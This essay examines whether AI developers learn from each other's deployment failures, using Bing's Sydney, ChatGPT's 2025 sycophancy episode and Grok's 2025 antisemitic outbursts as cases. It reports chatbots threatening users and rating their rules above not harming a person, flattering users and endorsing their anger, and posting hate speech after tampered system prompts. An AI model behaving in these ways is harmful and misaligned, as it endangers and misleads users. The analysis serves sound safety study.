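# Do AI developers learn from each other's deployment failures?

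## What it means for a lesson to pass from one developer to another

When one company's AI chatbot fails in public, other developers could study the failure and avoid repeating it. It is hard to establish whether they do, because similar failures at two companies can have very different causes.

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a new Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to a limited group of users. With some of them, it soon took on a persona that Microsoft had not designed. It ended conversations angrily when users questioned its answers and claimed to be sentient, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. When one user turned out to be a journalist, it replied that it felt "betrayed and angry" (Fortune, 2023). In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler,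 posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

The two outbursts had little content in common, but the companies' explanations overlap. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (February 2023) that its model sometimes tried to "respond or reflect in the tone in which it is being asked". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length a statement in which the xAI team partly blamed an instruction to understand the tone of a user's post and reflect it in the reply. A warning about chatbots copying their users' tone had therefore been public for more than two years when Grok ran with an instruction to do so. The parts of xAI's statement that Engadget quoted don't mention Bing. It is also not obvious that the older warning would have helped, since Microsoft was describing something its model did without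 being told to, while xAI had instructed Grok to do it.

### How a chatbot gets its character

A company deploys a model when it lets people use it for real purposes, rather than only testing it in-house. Deployment is rarely a single event. Microsoft drew the Bing chatbot's first users from a waiting list and changed the product daily, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. Any such change can introduce a failure, as did the update behind Grok's outburst, which was live for 16 hours.

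A large language model is first trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and a model that does this well can continue the speech of almost any character. Post-training then shapes it into one character, a helpful assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with a set of reward signals (for correctness, safety, whether users like them, and so on), and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model's behavior depends heavily on the weight given to each signal. In April 2025 OpenAI added, among other changes, a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By its own early assessment, the changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check,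 and ChatGPT began to flatter its users and endorse their anger and impulsive plans.

The character that results is the model's persona. A persona failure is a departure from the intended character, for example when a chatbot threatens users or adopts a hostile identity. Post-training seems to hold the persona in place less firmly than one might expect. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three openly available models to play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. In each model, the main line of variation ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers, and the default assistant sat close to the consultants and reviewers. Pushing a model's activity away from that end made the model more likely to take on other identities. Their paper, *The Assistant Axis*, concludes that post-training steers a model toward this region but "only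 loosely tethers" it there.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's first message. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company's account of its safety measures, calls it the "metaprompt" and says that the model receives it with each user message, along with the recent conversation and the top search results. Because the system prompt is only text, a developer can change it without retraining the model. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce its flattery, whereas the full return to the earlier model took about 24 hours. Such easy changes can also cause harm. At xAI, a code change brought discarded instructions back into use, and Grok's behaviour changed overnight.

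Finally, the recent conversation goes back into the model with every new message, so as a chat grows, more of the model's input comes from the chat and less from the developer. Researchers call a gradual slide away from the intended character "persona drift." Li and colleagues found it in 2024 within eight rounds when a Meta model, LLaMA-2-70B, conversed with itself, according to the review of earlier work in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). Lu and colleagues measured it with simulated users, in conversations of up to 15 exchanges. Their models stayed in character through coding and writing tasks but drifted when the simulated user worked through emotional troubles or pressed them on AI self-awareness.

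### What a lesson consists of

A deployment lesson is something a developer learned from a system in use or under test. It can contain a symptom (what the system did), a cause (why it did it) and a remedy (what stopped it or should stop it). Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI gave some of each in their accounts of their failures. Microsoft described its remedy in a separate post, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*.

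| Failure | Symptom | Cause, according to the company | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing, February 2023 | Repetitive or off-tone replies in chats of 15 or more questions | Long chats confuse the model about which question it is answering; the model copies the user's tone | At most 5 exchanges per chat and 50 per day, with the history cleared after each chat |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Flattery; support for users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans | Several changes to training, harmless one by one, jointly weakened the main reward signal | New system prompt, return to the earlier model, tests for flattery before future launches |
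| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic replies, praise for Hitler | Discarded instructions came back: don't fear giving offence, match the tone of the post, reply like a human | Removal of the old code, a rebuilt system, publication of the new system prompt |

Publishing only the symptom of a failure may teach other developers very little. Microsoft's Tay praised Hitler in 2016, less than 24 hours after its release on Twitter, so the risk was already known when Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). A developer who knew about Tay would have known to worry about this kind of failure, but not which part of its own system to inspect. News coverage mostly describes only the symptom. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of a public database of AI failures compiled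 mainly from media reports, accepts the criticism that such reports generally lack the technical detail a developer would need to avoid the same mistake.

The cause of a failure determines which remedies make sense. A developer that learned from Bing only that long chats go wrong would naturally limit their length, as Microsoft did. But in experiments by Lu and colleagues, the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, though for only about 10 per cent of the change from the reply before. That suggests the kind of message matters more than the number of messages, although what a user writes late in a chat also depends on what came earlier. A short conversation with a distressed user could therefore go wrong well within the limit. The same work led the researchers to keep the model's internal activity within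 its normal assistant range, a remedy they would not have found from the symptom alone. In two of the models, this cut harmful answers to prompts designed to draw the model out of character by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on four tests of ability.

A published cause can also be wrong, or contested within the company that published it. Microsoft introduced its two causes with "We believe". xAI blamed the revived instructions, but on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", a post that Maginative (2025) reproduced. He may have meant Grok's general leanings rather than that week's outburst. Still, a rival would check its own instructions if it followed xAI's statement, but its training data if it followed Musk's post.

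Accounts of the same failure can vary in quality. OpenAI published two explanations of the flattery episode within days of each other. The programmer Simon Willison found the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good outage post-mortem, the report a software company writes after a service goes down to explain what failed, why, and what changed (Willison, 2025). The second also explained why the company's checks had missed the problem, which most accounts of failures omit. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the test users liked it. That explanation may be the most useful part for another developer with similar checks.

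### The four steps of transfer

Transfer happens when a lesson learned at one developer changes what another developer does. Organisations that study their own mistakes draw the line in much the same place. NATO (2022), in its handbook on the subject, separates a lesson identified, which is a recommendation resting on analysed experience, from a lesson learned, which requires a change in how people work. Between companies the path has four steps:

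1. Disclosure: the lesson gets out of the first company.
2. Notice: somebody at a second company takes it in.
3. Adoption: the second company changes its practice.
4. Prevention: the failure does not recur there.

A lesson can stall at any stage, and other people may never notice it. GAO's *NASA* (2002), a review by the US Congress's auditors, describes a database of more than 900 lessons that NASA required its managers to consult. Managers told the auditors that they were unfamiliar with lessons from other NASA centres and got most of what they knew from program reviews and informal talks with colleagues. These managers all worked for one agency and weren't competing for customers.

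The last step can fail even when everything before it goes well. Take two invented companies, Alder and Birch. Alder's customer-service chatbot turns abusive in long chats, because it picks up the tone of angry customers. Alder publishes the symptom, the cause and its remedy, a limit of ten exchanges per chat. An engineer at Birch reads the account, and Birch adopts the same limit. But Birch's chatbot also writes a summary of each customer's past chats and feeds it into the next one. The anger outlives the limit, and a month later Birch's chatbot is insulting customers too. Disclosure, notice and adoption all took place, and prevention did not. What made the remedy work at Alder was the clean start after ten exchanges, and Alder's account gave the number without the reason. (Microsoft did give the reason in 2023: context has to go at the end of each session "so the model won't get confused".)

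### Why the evidence is hard to read

An outsider would see only the insults at Birch, and would probably conclude that Birch had ignored Alder's warning. If the limit had worked, the outsider would have seen nothing. A failure that a company prevents produces no news story or database entry unless the company chooses to describe what it changed and why. Any tally of public failures therefore misses the cases where a company learned from another's failure and avoided repeating it, so it will tend to make developers look worse at learning from each other than they are. Nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

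Private channels add to the difficulty. Several leading developers share safety information confidentially through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the forum's first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements" across member firms, but does not identify any of the improvements. The claim may well be true, but it cannot be checked, so it is weak evidence either way.

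When one company's failure recurs at another, outsiders can see the recurrence but not its cause. The first company may never have disclosed the lesson, or nobody at the second may have noticed the disclosure. The account may have been too vague to use. The second company may have tried the remedy without success, like Birch. Or it may have known the lesson and decided not to follow it, which is not a failure to learn. Telling these cases apart takes evidence about what people at the second company knew and when.

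Similar safeguards at two companies are also hard to interpret. In August 2025, 30 months after Microsoft's post on long Bing chats, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and mentioned that ChatGPT nudges users to take a break during very long sessions. OpenAI had every opportunity to learn this from Bing, since it supplied Bing's model and tested it jointly with Microsoft before launch. But it wrote only that it had "learned over time", so it may have learned from Bing or from its own users. If a second developer reaches the same lesson through its own failure or research, without using the first developer's, that is independent rediscovery rather than transfer, however similar the remedies are.

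Rediscovery is probably common. Lu and colleagues tested models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and all three drifted in the same kinds of conversation. The main way personas varied was also nearly the same in all three, and it was already present in the one model they also analyzed before post-training. They think it probably comes from the training text. If so, companies that train on similar text will run into similar failures whether or not they read each other's post-mortems, and some will arrive at similar fixes.

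The most convincing evidence of transfer is a second developer stating that it changed something because of the first one's disclosure. Without such a statement, a change that soon follows the disclosure and copies a peculiar detail of the remedy is suggestive, and a mere resemblance is weak evidence. For each case, it helps to ask what the first developer disclosed (symptom, cause, remedy or some mixture) and when, because a lesson disclosed after the second developer's failure could not have prevented it. It also helps to ask who responded, what they changed, and whether the failure recurred. The lack of a recurrence is evidence of learning only if the second developer's product could have failed in the same way in the first place.

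## Bing's Sydney in 2023 and what other developers could learn from it

Seven years before its Bing chatbot became hostile to users, Microsoft had to withdraw another chatbot, Tay, for its behaviour. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, where anyone could talk to it, and promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within a day Tay had denied the Holocaust and abused a female game developer, as Ingram reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016), and Microsoft took it offline.

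Microsoft had designed Tay to repeat users' statements to keep them talking, apparently without any filter for racist terms, so users could make it post almost anything. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), blamed a coordinated attack by some users, and admitted that it had overlooked this kind of attack in its preparations. The year before, Gawker Media had got a Coca-Cola bot that retweeted fans' messages to retweet excerpts from *Mein Kampf*. Tay launched with much the same weakness, though Microsoft's engineers may never have thought of a soft-drink promotion as a precedent for an AI project.

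Microsoft's executives have said that Tay shaped what came later. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, described Tay as a catalysing event on a podcast in February 2023. A spokesperson credited "past learnings" with leading to the company's AI principles. Both claims are too general to check, but Bing's design did differ from Tay's in ways consistent with having learned from Tay. Microsoft opened Bing to a waiting list instead of the whole of Twitter. It also seems to have screened individual messages. *AI #1*, a newsletter roundup from February 2023, reports that when Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, got the chatbot to list destructive acts, a notice that it could not discuss the topic replaced the message.

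A banned-word filter would have caught many of Tay's posts. It was a poor defence against Sydney, the persona that surfaced in Bing, because a declaration of love to a married man contains no banned words. Microsoft had learned from Tay to worry about people feeding a bot offensive material, but nobody had done that in some of the best-known Bing exchanges.

### The complaints from India

Sydney was Microsoft's old code name for a chat feature it began testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney "became rude" after being compared with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic,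 though they closely resemble those Roose and others received three months later.

Another user besides Gupta wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, as Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*. The customer service representative on the forum asked whether this was a Bing issue. Marcus reproduced another complaint, dated 5 December, in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*.

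After the February headlines, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. If that is right, Microsoft failed to learn from those cases because it didn't notice them, even though it owned both the chatbot and the forum.

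The threads were public, so a rival could in principle have read them. Outsiders seem to have found them only around 20 February 2023, when Willison (2023) linked to Gupta's complaint as a "stunning new twist". Matsakis criticised Microsoft for not telling anyone about the Indian tests or what it had learned from them. The forum is now offline, but Willison links to an archived copy.

### What happened after the launch

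Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were posting exchanges like these.

One user asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water*, released in December 2022, was showing. The chatbot insisted that the film was not out yet because it was still February 2022. When the user corrected it, it threatened to end the conversation unless the user apologized. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives this as one of several examples.

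Marvin von Hagen tweeted the chatbot's confidential rules. The chatbot, which could search the web, found out, called him a threat to its "integrity and confidentiality" and told him that its rules mattered more than not harming him.

Roose talked to it for much longer. He asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for a person's hidden side, and it eventually said that it was called Sydney and loved him. When he tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, it gave him a sensible list of things to consider and then went back to telling him that it loved him, according to an NPR story that the station GBH republished.

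Roose's transcript fits Microsoft's explanation that long chats confused the model, but the other two cases fit it less well. The *Avatar* quarrel grew out of an ordinary search request and a mistake about the date, and von Hagen's trouble began with something the chatbot had found online. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, at the time called it "disingenuous" of Microsoft to treat the failures as just a matter of tone.

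### What Microsoft explained, and what outsiders guessed

Microsoft gave two causes for Sydney's behavior, long chats and the copying of users' tone. It said the second took a lot of prompting, so most people would never encounter it. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that there were a handful of bad cases among the million testers Bing had by then.

Several executives also argued that Microsoft could not have found the problem before launch. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". The Bing team wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate chats. The complaints from India weaken this argument, because Microsoft's own field trial had apparently turned up the problem eleven weeks before launch. A company can also hold long conversations with its chatbot without involving the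 public, and critics told NPR that more laboratory testing might have caught the behaviour. Testing long and emotional conversations before launch would have been an easy and useful lesson for other developers, but Microsoft's executives concluded nearly the opposite, that only real users could have found the fault.

*Building the New Bing*, by Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of search, was the closest Microsoft came to a technical account. When a user asks something, a component called the Orchestrator generates search queries. Bing's results go to OpenAI's model, which uses them to write an answer. Ribas called this "grounding" and said it reduced inaccuracies. He did not say how Microsoft or OpenAI had post-trained the model.

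The most detailed outside guess about why Sydney misbehaved came from a writer known as Gwern, whose comment *AI #1* reproduced. Gwern proposed that Bing ran on GPT-4, then unreleased, and that the model had been tuned in a hurry on sample dialogues, whereas ChatGPT had been trained on people's judgements of its answers. Gwern suggested that unpredictable search results in the input would make such a loosely trained model even more erratic. As evidence, Gwern pointed to Sydney's habit of repeating itself, which is typical of models without ChatGPT's kind of training, and to signs that Microsoft was racing to launch before Google.

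Gwern was right that the model was GPT-4. The claim about the missing training remains unconfirmed, and Gupta's complaint complicates it. If the Indian trial still ran on an older model in November 2022, some of the hostility predated the switch to GPT-4, and a rushed GPT-4 can't fully explain it. But OpenAI had shared the new model with Microsoft that summer, so the trial may already have switched to it.

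Narayanan suggested a different cause. He thought OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering toxic output from ChatGPT and found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed those guardrails. According to Gwern, there were few guardrails to remove. The blogger behind Stratechery, who spent hours trying to bring Sydney out, found that the chatbot tended to return to its Bing persona whenever its latest answer was a search result. This suggests that the recent content of a chat mattered as well as its length.

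A rival that accepted Microsoft's explanation would shorten its chats, while one that accepted Gwern's would finish post-training before launch. Microsoft could have shown which was right with a full post-mortem, but it does not seem to have published one. Its posts from February 2023 leave out how the model was trained, what happened to the complaints from India, and why the chatbot could turn hostile in a dispute about film times.

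### OpenAI's reported warning

OpenAI may have foreseen the problem. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that, before the launch, OpenAI had warned Microsoft about rushing OpenAI's technology into Bing "without training it more" and had suggested moving more slowly, but Microsoft went ahead. HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn’t ready* reproduces the Journal's wording.

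If the report is accurate, OpenAI's warning reached the right people at Microsoft in time but changed nothing, even though the two companies had unusually close ties. Microsoft had taken a 49 per cent stake in OpenAI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Rival developers have no such ties, so their warnings would presumably carry even less weight.

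The evidence is thin, though, because every later article on the warning rests on the same Journal story, which relied on unnamed people. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* says Microsoft told reporters that it "doesn't comment on rumors or speculation", and OpenAI did not immediately reply. People close to OpenAI also had a reason to blame someone else for the failure. And the warning was only partly a deployment lesson, because it was a prediction from the model's maker, although OpenAI had been running ChatGPT for a couple of months.

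Competition may explain why Microsoft ignored the advice to train the model more and go more slowly. Narayanan told NPR that a company that tries to anticipate every kind of conversation may take so long that a competitor undercuts it. Microsoft may also have lacked the data and methods it needed to train the model more. Its employees complained of having no direct access to OpenAI's models, Engadget reported, and Gwern suspected that the two companies shared as little as they could. But Microsoft could have gone more slowly without any help from OpenAI.

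### The limit on chat length

On 17 February, Microsoft capped chats at 5 exchanges each and 50 exchanges per day. It justified the limits with usage data showing that most people found their answer within 5 exchanges and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. At that rate, a million testers having just one conversation each would produce about 10,000 chats of that length.

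The cap annoyed users, and Microsoft began loosening it within a week. The limit rose to 6 exchanges per chat and 60 per day, then in March to 10 and 120 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*). By 31 March it was 20 and 200 (Tech Newsday, 2023, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit*), and on 1 June it reached 30 and 300 (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*).

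Six weeks after introducing the cap, Microsoft allowed chats longer than 15 questions, the length at which it had first noticed trouble. By June it allowed chats of 30 questions. If anything was still restraining Sydney by then, it must have been something other than the cap. Microsoft had made the chatbot decline many questions, including those about its feelings, and let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" answers. Ribas wrote that the caps would rise as his team improved the model's grounding and tone, but he didn't explain how it was doing that.

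The cap was the part of Microsoft's remedy that other developers could see and copy, but Microsoft treated it as temporary. The changes that let Microsoft relax the cap would probably have been more useful to them, but Microsoft described those changes only in outline.

### Did Google copy the cap?

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to people in the US and UK on 21 March 2023, 32 days after Microsoft capped the length of Bing chats. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), the launch post, listed "capping the number of exchanges in a dialogue" among the guardrails meant to keep conversations "helpful and on topic". It did not mention Bing.

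*Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* (2023), an MIT Technology Review article reprinted by SecurityInfoWatch, explains that language models are more likely to produce erratic replies the longer a conversation lasts, and cites Bing's stranger replies as an example. The reporter gives this explanation without attributing it to anyone at Google. Google would not give its exact limit on conversation length, but said it would start low and change with user feedback.

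The argument that Google learned from Sydney is based on timing and similarity. Sydney had been on the front page of the New York Times a month before Bard launched, so people at Google certainly knew about it. Bard then launched with a cap on conversation length, which Microsoft had just adopted for Bing, and Google had a similar plan to relax the cap later.

But Google could have come up with the idea of limiting chat length without Sydney's example. It built Bard on LaMDA, a model it had worked on for years. In 2022 one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, published conversations in which LaMDA claimed to feel joy and to fear being turned off. Google therefore had its own example of a chatbot talking about an inner life months before anyone outside Microsoft's tests had heard of Sydney. In February 2023, a factual error in a Bard promotional clip also wiped about $100 billion off Google's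 market value, which would make any company cautious about its next step. And limiting the length of a chat is an obvious precaution for anyone who knows how chatbots work.

If Google had copied an odd feature of Microsoft's rule, that would have been stronger evidence that it learned from Bing. The daily limit was one such feature, since it does nothing to keep a single conversation short. *AI #1* speculated that it was partly there to save money. Bard limited the questions in each chat but not the number of chats, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google starts opening access to its Bard chatbot* (2023). So Google adopted only the per-chat limit, which any careful engineer might have thought of independently and a thoughtful copier would also have kept.

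Sydney probably had some influence on Bard, at least on how low Google set its limit on conversation length. A dated design document showing whether Google had planned a limit before February 2023 would be much better evidence than the similarity between Bard's limit and Bing's, but Google has not released one.

The evidence is even weaker for developers other than Google. None appears to have said publicly that it changed a product because of Sydney, and the episode did not visibly slow anyone down. Within about two weeks of Roose's article, the maker of Snapchat announced a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, and Meta formed a new group to work on generative AI, NPR reported. Some of the closest attention came from people outside the companies, who compiled the exchanges in posts such as *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* and began to theorise about why models take on hostile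 characters.

### ChatGPT and long conversations

The clearest sign that Sydney's lesson did not prevent later trouble comes from OpenAI, which built Sydney's model. In August 2025, the company admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards, which included directing people in distress towards help, can weaken in long conversations. The model might then produce harmful content that it would normally block, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025).

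This failure resembled Sydney's in that the developer's intended behaviour weakened as the conversation grew. But Sydney had become hostile, whereas a chatbot can stay friendly while its safeguards slip. A developer that learned from Bing only to look for chatbots insulting people would have been looking for the wrong thing.

OpenAI almost certainly knew about the earlier problem and the cap, which Microsoft had announced publicly. It probably knew about the general weakness but had no remedy it was willing to use. Users had objected to Bing's cap almost immediately, and a tight limit would hurt ChatGPT more because many people use it for long pieces of work or for companionship.

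Microsoft's remedy also included clearing the context after each session, whereas OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to a user's previous conversations. THE Journal described this ability as an additional challenge for keeping safeguards consistent. Users value the feature, but it removed some of the protection that a fresh start provides.

OpenAI's own account of its 2025 lesson does not credit Bing, so it best fits independent rediscovery. Common sense could explain a suspicion that long chats are risky, but someone had to observe or measure that ChatGPT's safeguards became less reliable in them. OpenAI may have learned partly from Microsoft, but no statement or copied detail supports this. The long gap also counts against it, unless OpenAI already had the knowledge and prioritized other work.

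OpenAI's later remedies also look little like Microsoft's. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts and updated the model itself. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65 to 80 per cent drop in responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* adds that the new model was more than 95 per cent reliable in long and difficult conversations. Both figures come from OpenAI's own tests. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further updates in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* to help ChatGPT recognise danger that builds up gradually over a conversation.

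## Grok's repeated failures in 2025

xAI did not need another company's disclosures to learn from Grok's failures in 2025. It had the logs, the code and the prompts, and it could question the engineers who had made the changes. Even so, Grok failed in public at least five times between February and July. In three of those cases, xAI said that Grok had been running on instructions it should not have received. If xAI struggled to apply its own lessons from one month to the next, it would presumably have found a competitor's lessons harder still.

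| Date (2025) | What Grok did | Duration | Cause, according to xAI | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 22 February | Said that Trump and Musk deserved the death penalty | Short, until users posted screenshots | None given at the time | A line in the prompt against commenting on the death penalty; a permanent fix to follow |
| 23 February | Ignored sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | Short, until users reported it | An employee changed the prompt without approval | Reversal of the change |
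| 14 May | Raised "white genocide" in unrelated replies | Several hours | An "unauthorized modification" of the prompt | Review of prompt changes, constant monitoring, published prompts |
| 7–8 July | Praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies | 16 hours | A code change revived discarded instructions | Old instructions deleted, code rebuilt, more testing |
| 9–15 July | Gave its surname as "MechaHitler"; looked up Musk's opinions before answering | Under a week | Web searches about itself and its makers | New lines in the prompt; a fix to the model to follow |

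### February and May

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February. Within days users were sharing screenshots in which it said that Trump and Musk deserved to die. Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder in charge of engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure", according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. The company added a line to the prompt to keep Grok off the subject, and promised a permanent fix once it had found the root cause, as reported in The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). The line did not hold. With a little prodding, users got Grok to go on suggesting that Trump should die, according to 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a documentary video from an organisation that gives career advice.

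Next, users who read Grok's prompt found an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He was pleased with the outcome, because users could read the prompt and had complained, and xAI had immediately reversed the change. This is a fair description of how xAI caught the problem, but in the posts Nolan quoted, Babuschkin announced nothing that would stop another employee from doing the same. The Decoder added that xAI's reviewers had reportedly missed the change before a larger update went out, so xAI already had some form of review in February.

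By April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X. The Decoder got the same cautious answer from two versions of Grok and when it reworded its questions, and took this as a sign that xAI had made the change deliberately. Whether xAI wanted Grok to lean a certain way and whether it controlled what went into the prompt are separate questions, but outsiders can't easily tell them apart.

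Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok spent several hours on 14 May bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about unrelated topics such as baseball. Grok told users that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide "as real and racially motivated", according to Hall's *Grok's Nazi turn is the latest in a long line*. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is poor evidence, but xAI confirmed that somebody had tampered with the prompt. The company gave the same explanation after Grok engaged in Holocaust denial.

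The change was made at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* notes that the hour led many people to suspect Musk himself, though this is a guess from the timing. The prompt was a plausible cause of Grok's behavior. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it is hard to make a model adopt one person's ideology quickly, and that editing the system prompt would be the way to force this.

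xAI promised three things afterwards. It would put checks in place so that nobody could change the prompts without review, which was the control that had failed in February. It would have staff watching Grok around the clock. And it published the prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

### How the July failure worked

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend xAI added new lines to the published prompt. One was an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as Fortune (2025) reported, and another was to not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Most early coverage blamed the second line when the antisemitic replies began on 8 July, and xAI deleted it that day. But in its statement of 12 July xAI blamed different instructions, which had not been in the published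 prompt at all. The company's account goes like this:

1. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that does its work before a post reaches Grok's language model. The model itself was not the cause, xAI said.
2. The update brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning instructions that the company had dropped but not deleted, and added them to the model's input. There were eleven. Most look harmless, such as replying in the language of the post.
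3. When someone tagged Grok in a thread, the model now read the thread with orders to reflect its tone, to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging, and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct".
4. If the thread was hateful, these orders pulled against Grok's usual values. The model gave priority to fitting in with the earlier posts, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.
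5. Any leaning that users had already drawn out of Grok in a thread, including hate speech, then grew stronger. Presumably this was because Grok's own replies became part of what it read the next time somebody tagged it.

xAI found the three lines it blamed through ablation, which means taking out parts of a system one at a time to see which of them matter. The third line also contained an order not to repeat information from the original post. xAI did not comment on that part, but it may have made things worse, since Grok could not simply restate a nasty post and had to add something of its own.

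The best-known thread began at 8 am Pacific time on 8 July, when a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. Somebody tagged Grok, which called the account's owner a radical leftist and remarked on the surname. When asked what it meant, Grok explained that the name was Jewish. Another user then asked which 20th-century figure would be best at dealing with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. As 80,000 Hours points out in its video, Grok would praise Hitler in one reply and call him a genocidal monster in the next, but people screenshotted the praise. 80,000 Hours also suggests that Grok may have been searching X for live posts and finding its own worst replies. If so, posts from across the site were shaping Grok's persona as well as those in the thread, though xAI did not mention this in its statement.

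xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 pm. It then deleted the revived instructions, rebuilt the surrounding code, and reran simulations of the threads that had set Grok off to confirm that the problem was gone. It also added monitoring tools and checks before release, and said that it would publish the new prompt.

### Could a few lines of text do this?

Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that a change in Grok's training would explain the episode better than a system prompt. He said that if a single line had been all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, that would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, was "very confident" that the same system prompt line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He presumed that xAI had been fine-tuning Grok,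 which means training it further on selected examples. He raised the possibility of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in general.

Both men commented before xAI's statement of 12 July and had the published "politically incorrect" line in mind. They were probably right that it was too weak to cause the failure. Their argument doesn't count against xAI's later explanation, which involved a longer and more aggressive set of instructions that the public had not yet seen.

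Some evidence supports xAI's account. According to reports Mowshowitz had seen, Grok seems to have behaved normally in its private tab while the public version was praising Hitler. If bad training were the whole explanation, both versions should have gone wrong, assuming they ran on the same model. They may not have. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the weekend's update was probably a "soft launch" of the next model, Grok 4, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. She expected a real fix to require retraining and prompt edits to serve only as "Band-Aids".

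Prompt edits changed Grok's answers a lot on some subjects and little on others. The New York Times tested successive versions of the prompt and found that by 11 July xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's summary. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. This uneven effect fits with The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, which reports that small changes to prompts and guardrails have "highly unpredictable" results.

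The historian Angus Johnston called the idea that users had manipulated Grok "easily falsified", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, because Grok had started some of the hateful exchanges without provocation. The Steinberg thread partly supports him. The post was a vile attack on white children, but it contained no antisemitism. An instruction to match the post's tone can explain Grok's aggression, but not its remark about the surname, which is a far-right meme. Grok must have got that from its training, from other posts on X, or from whoever tagged it.

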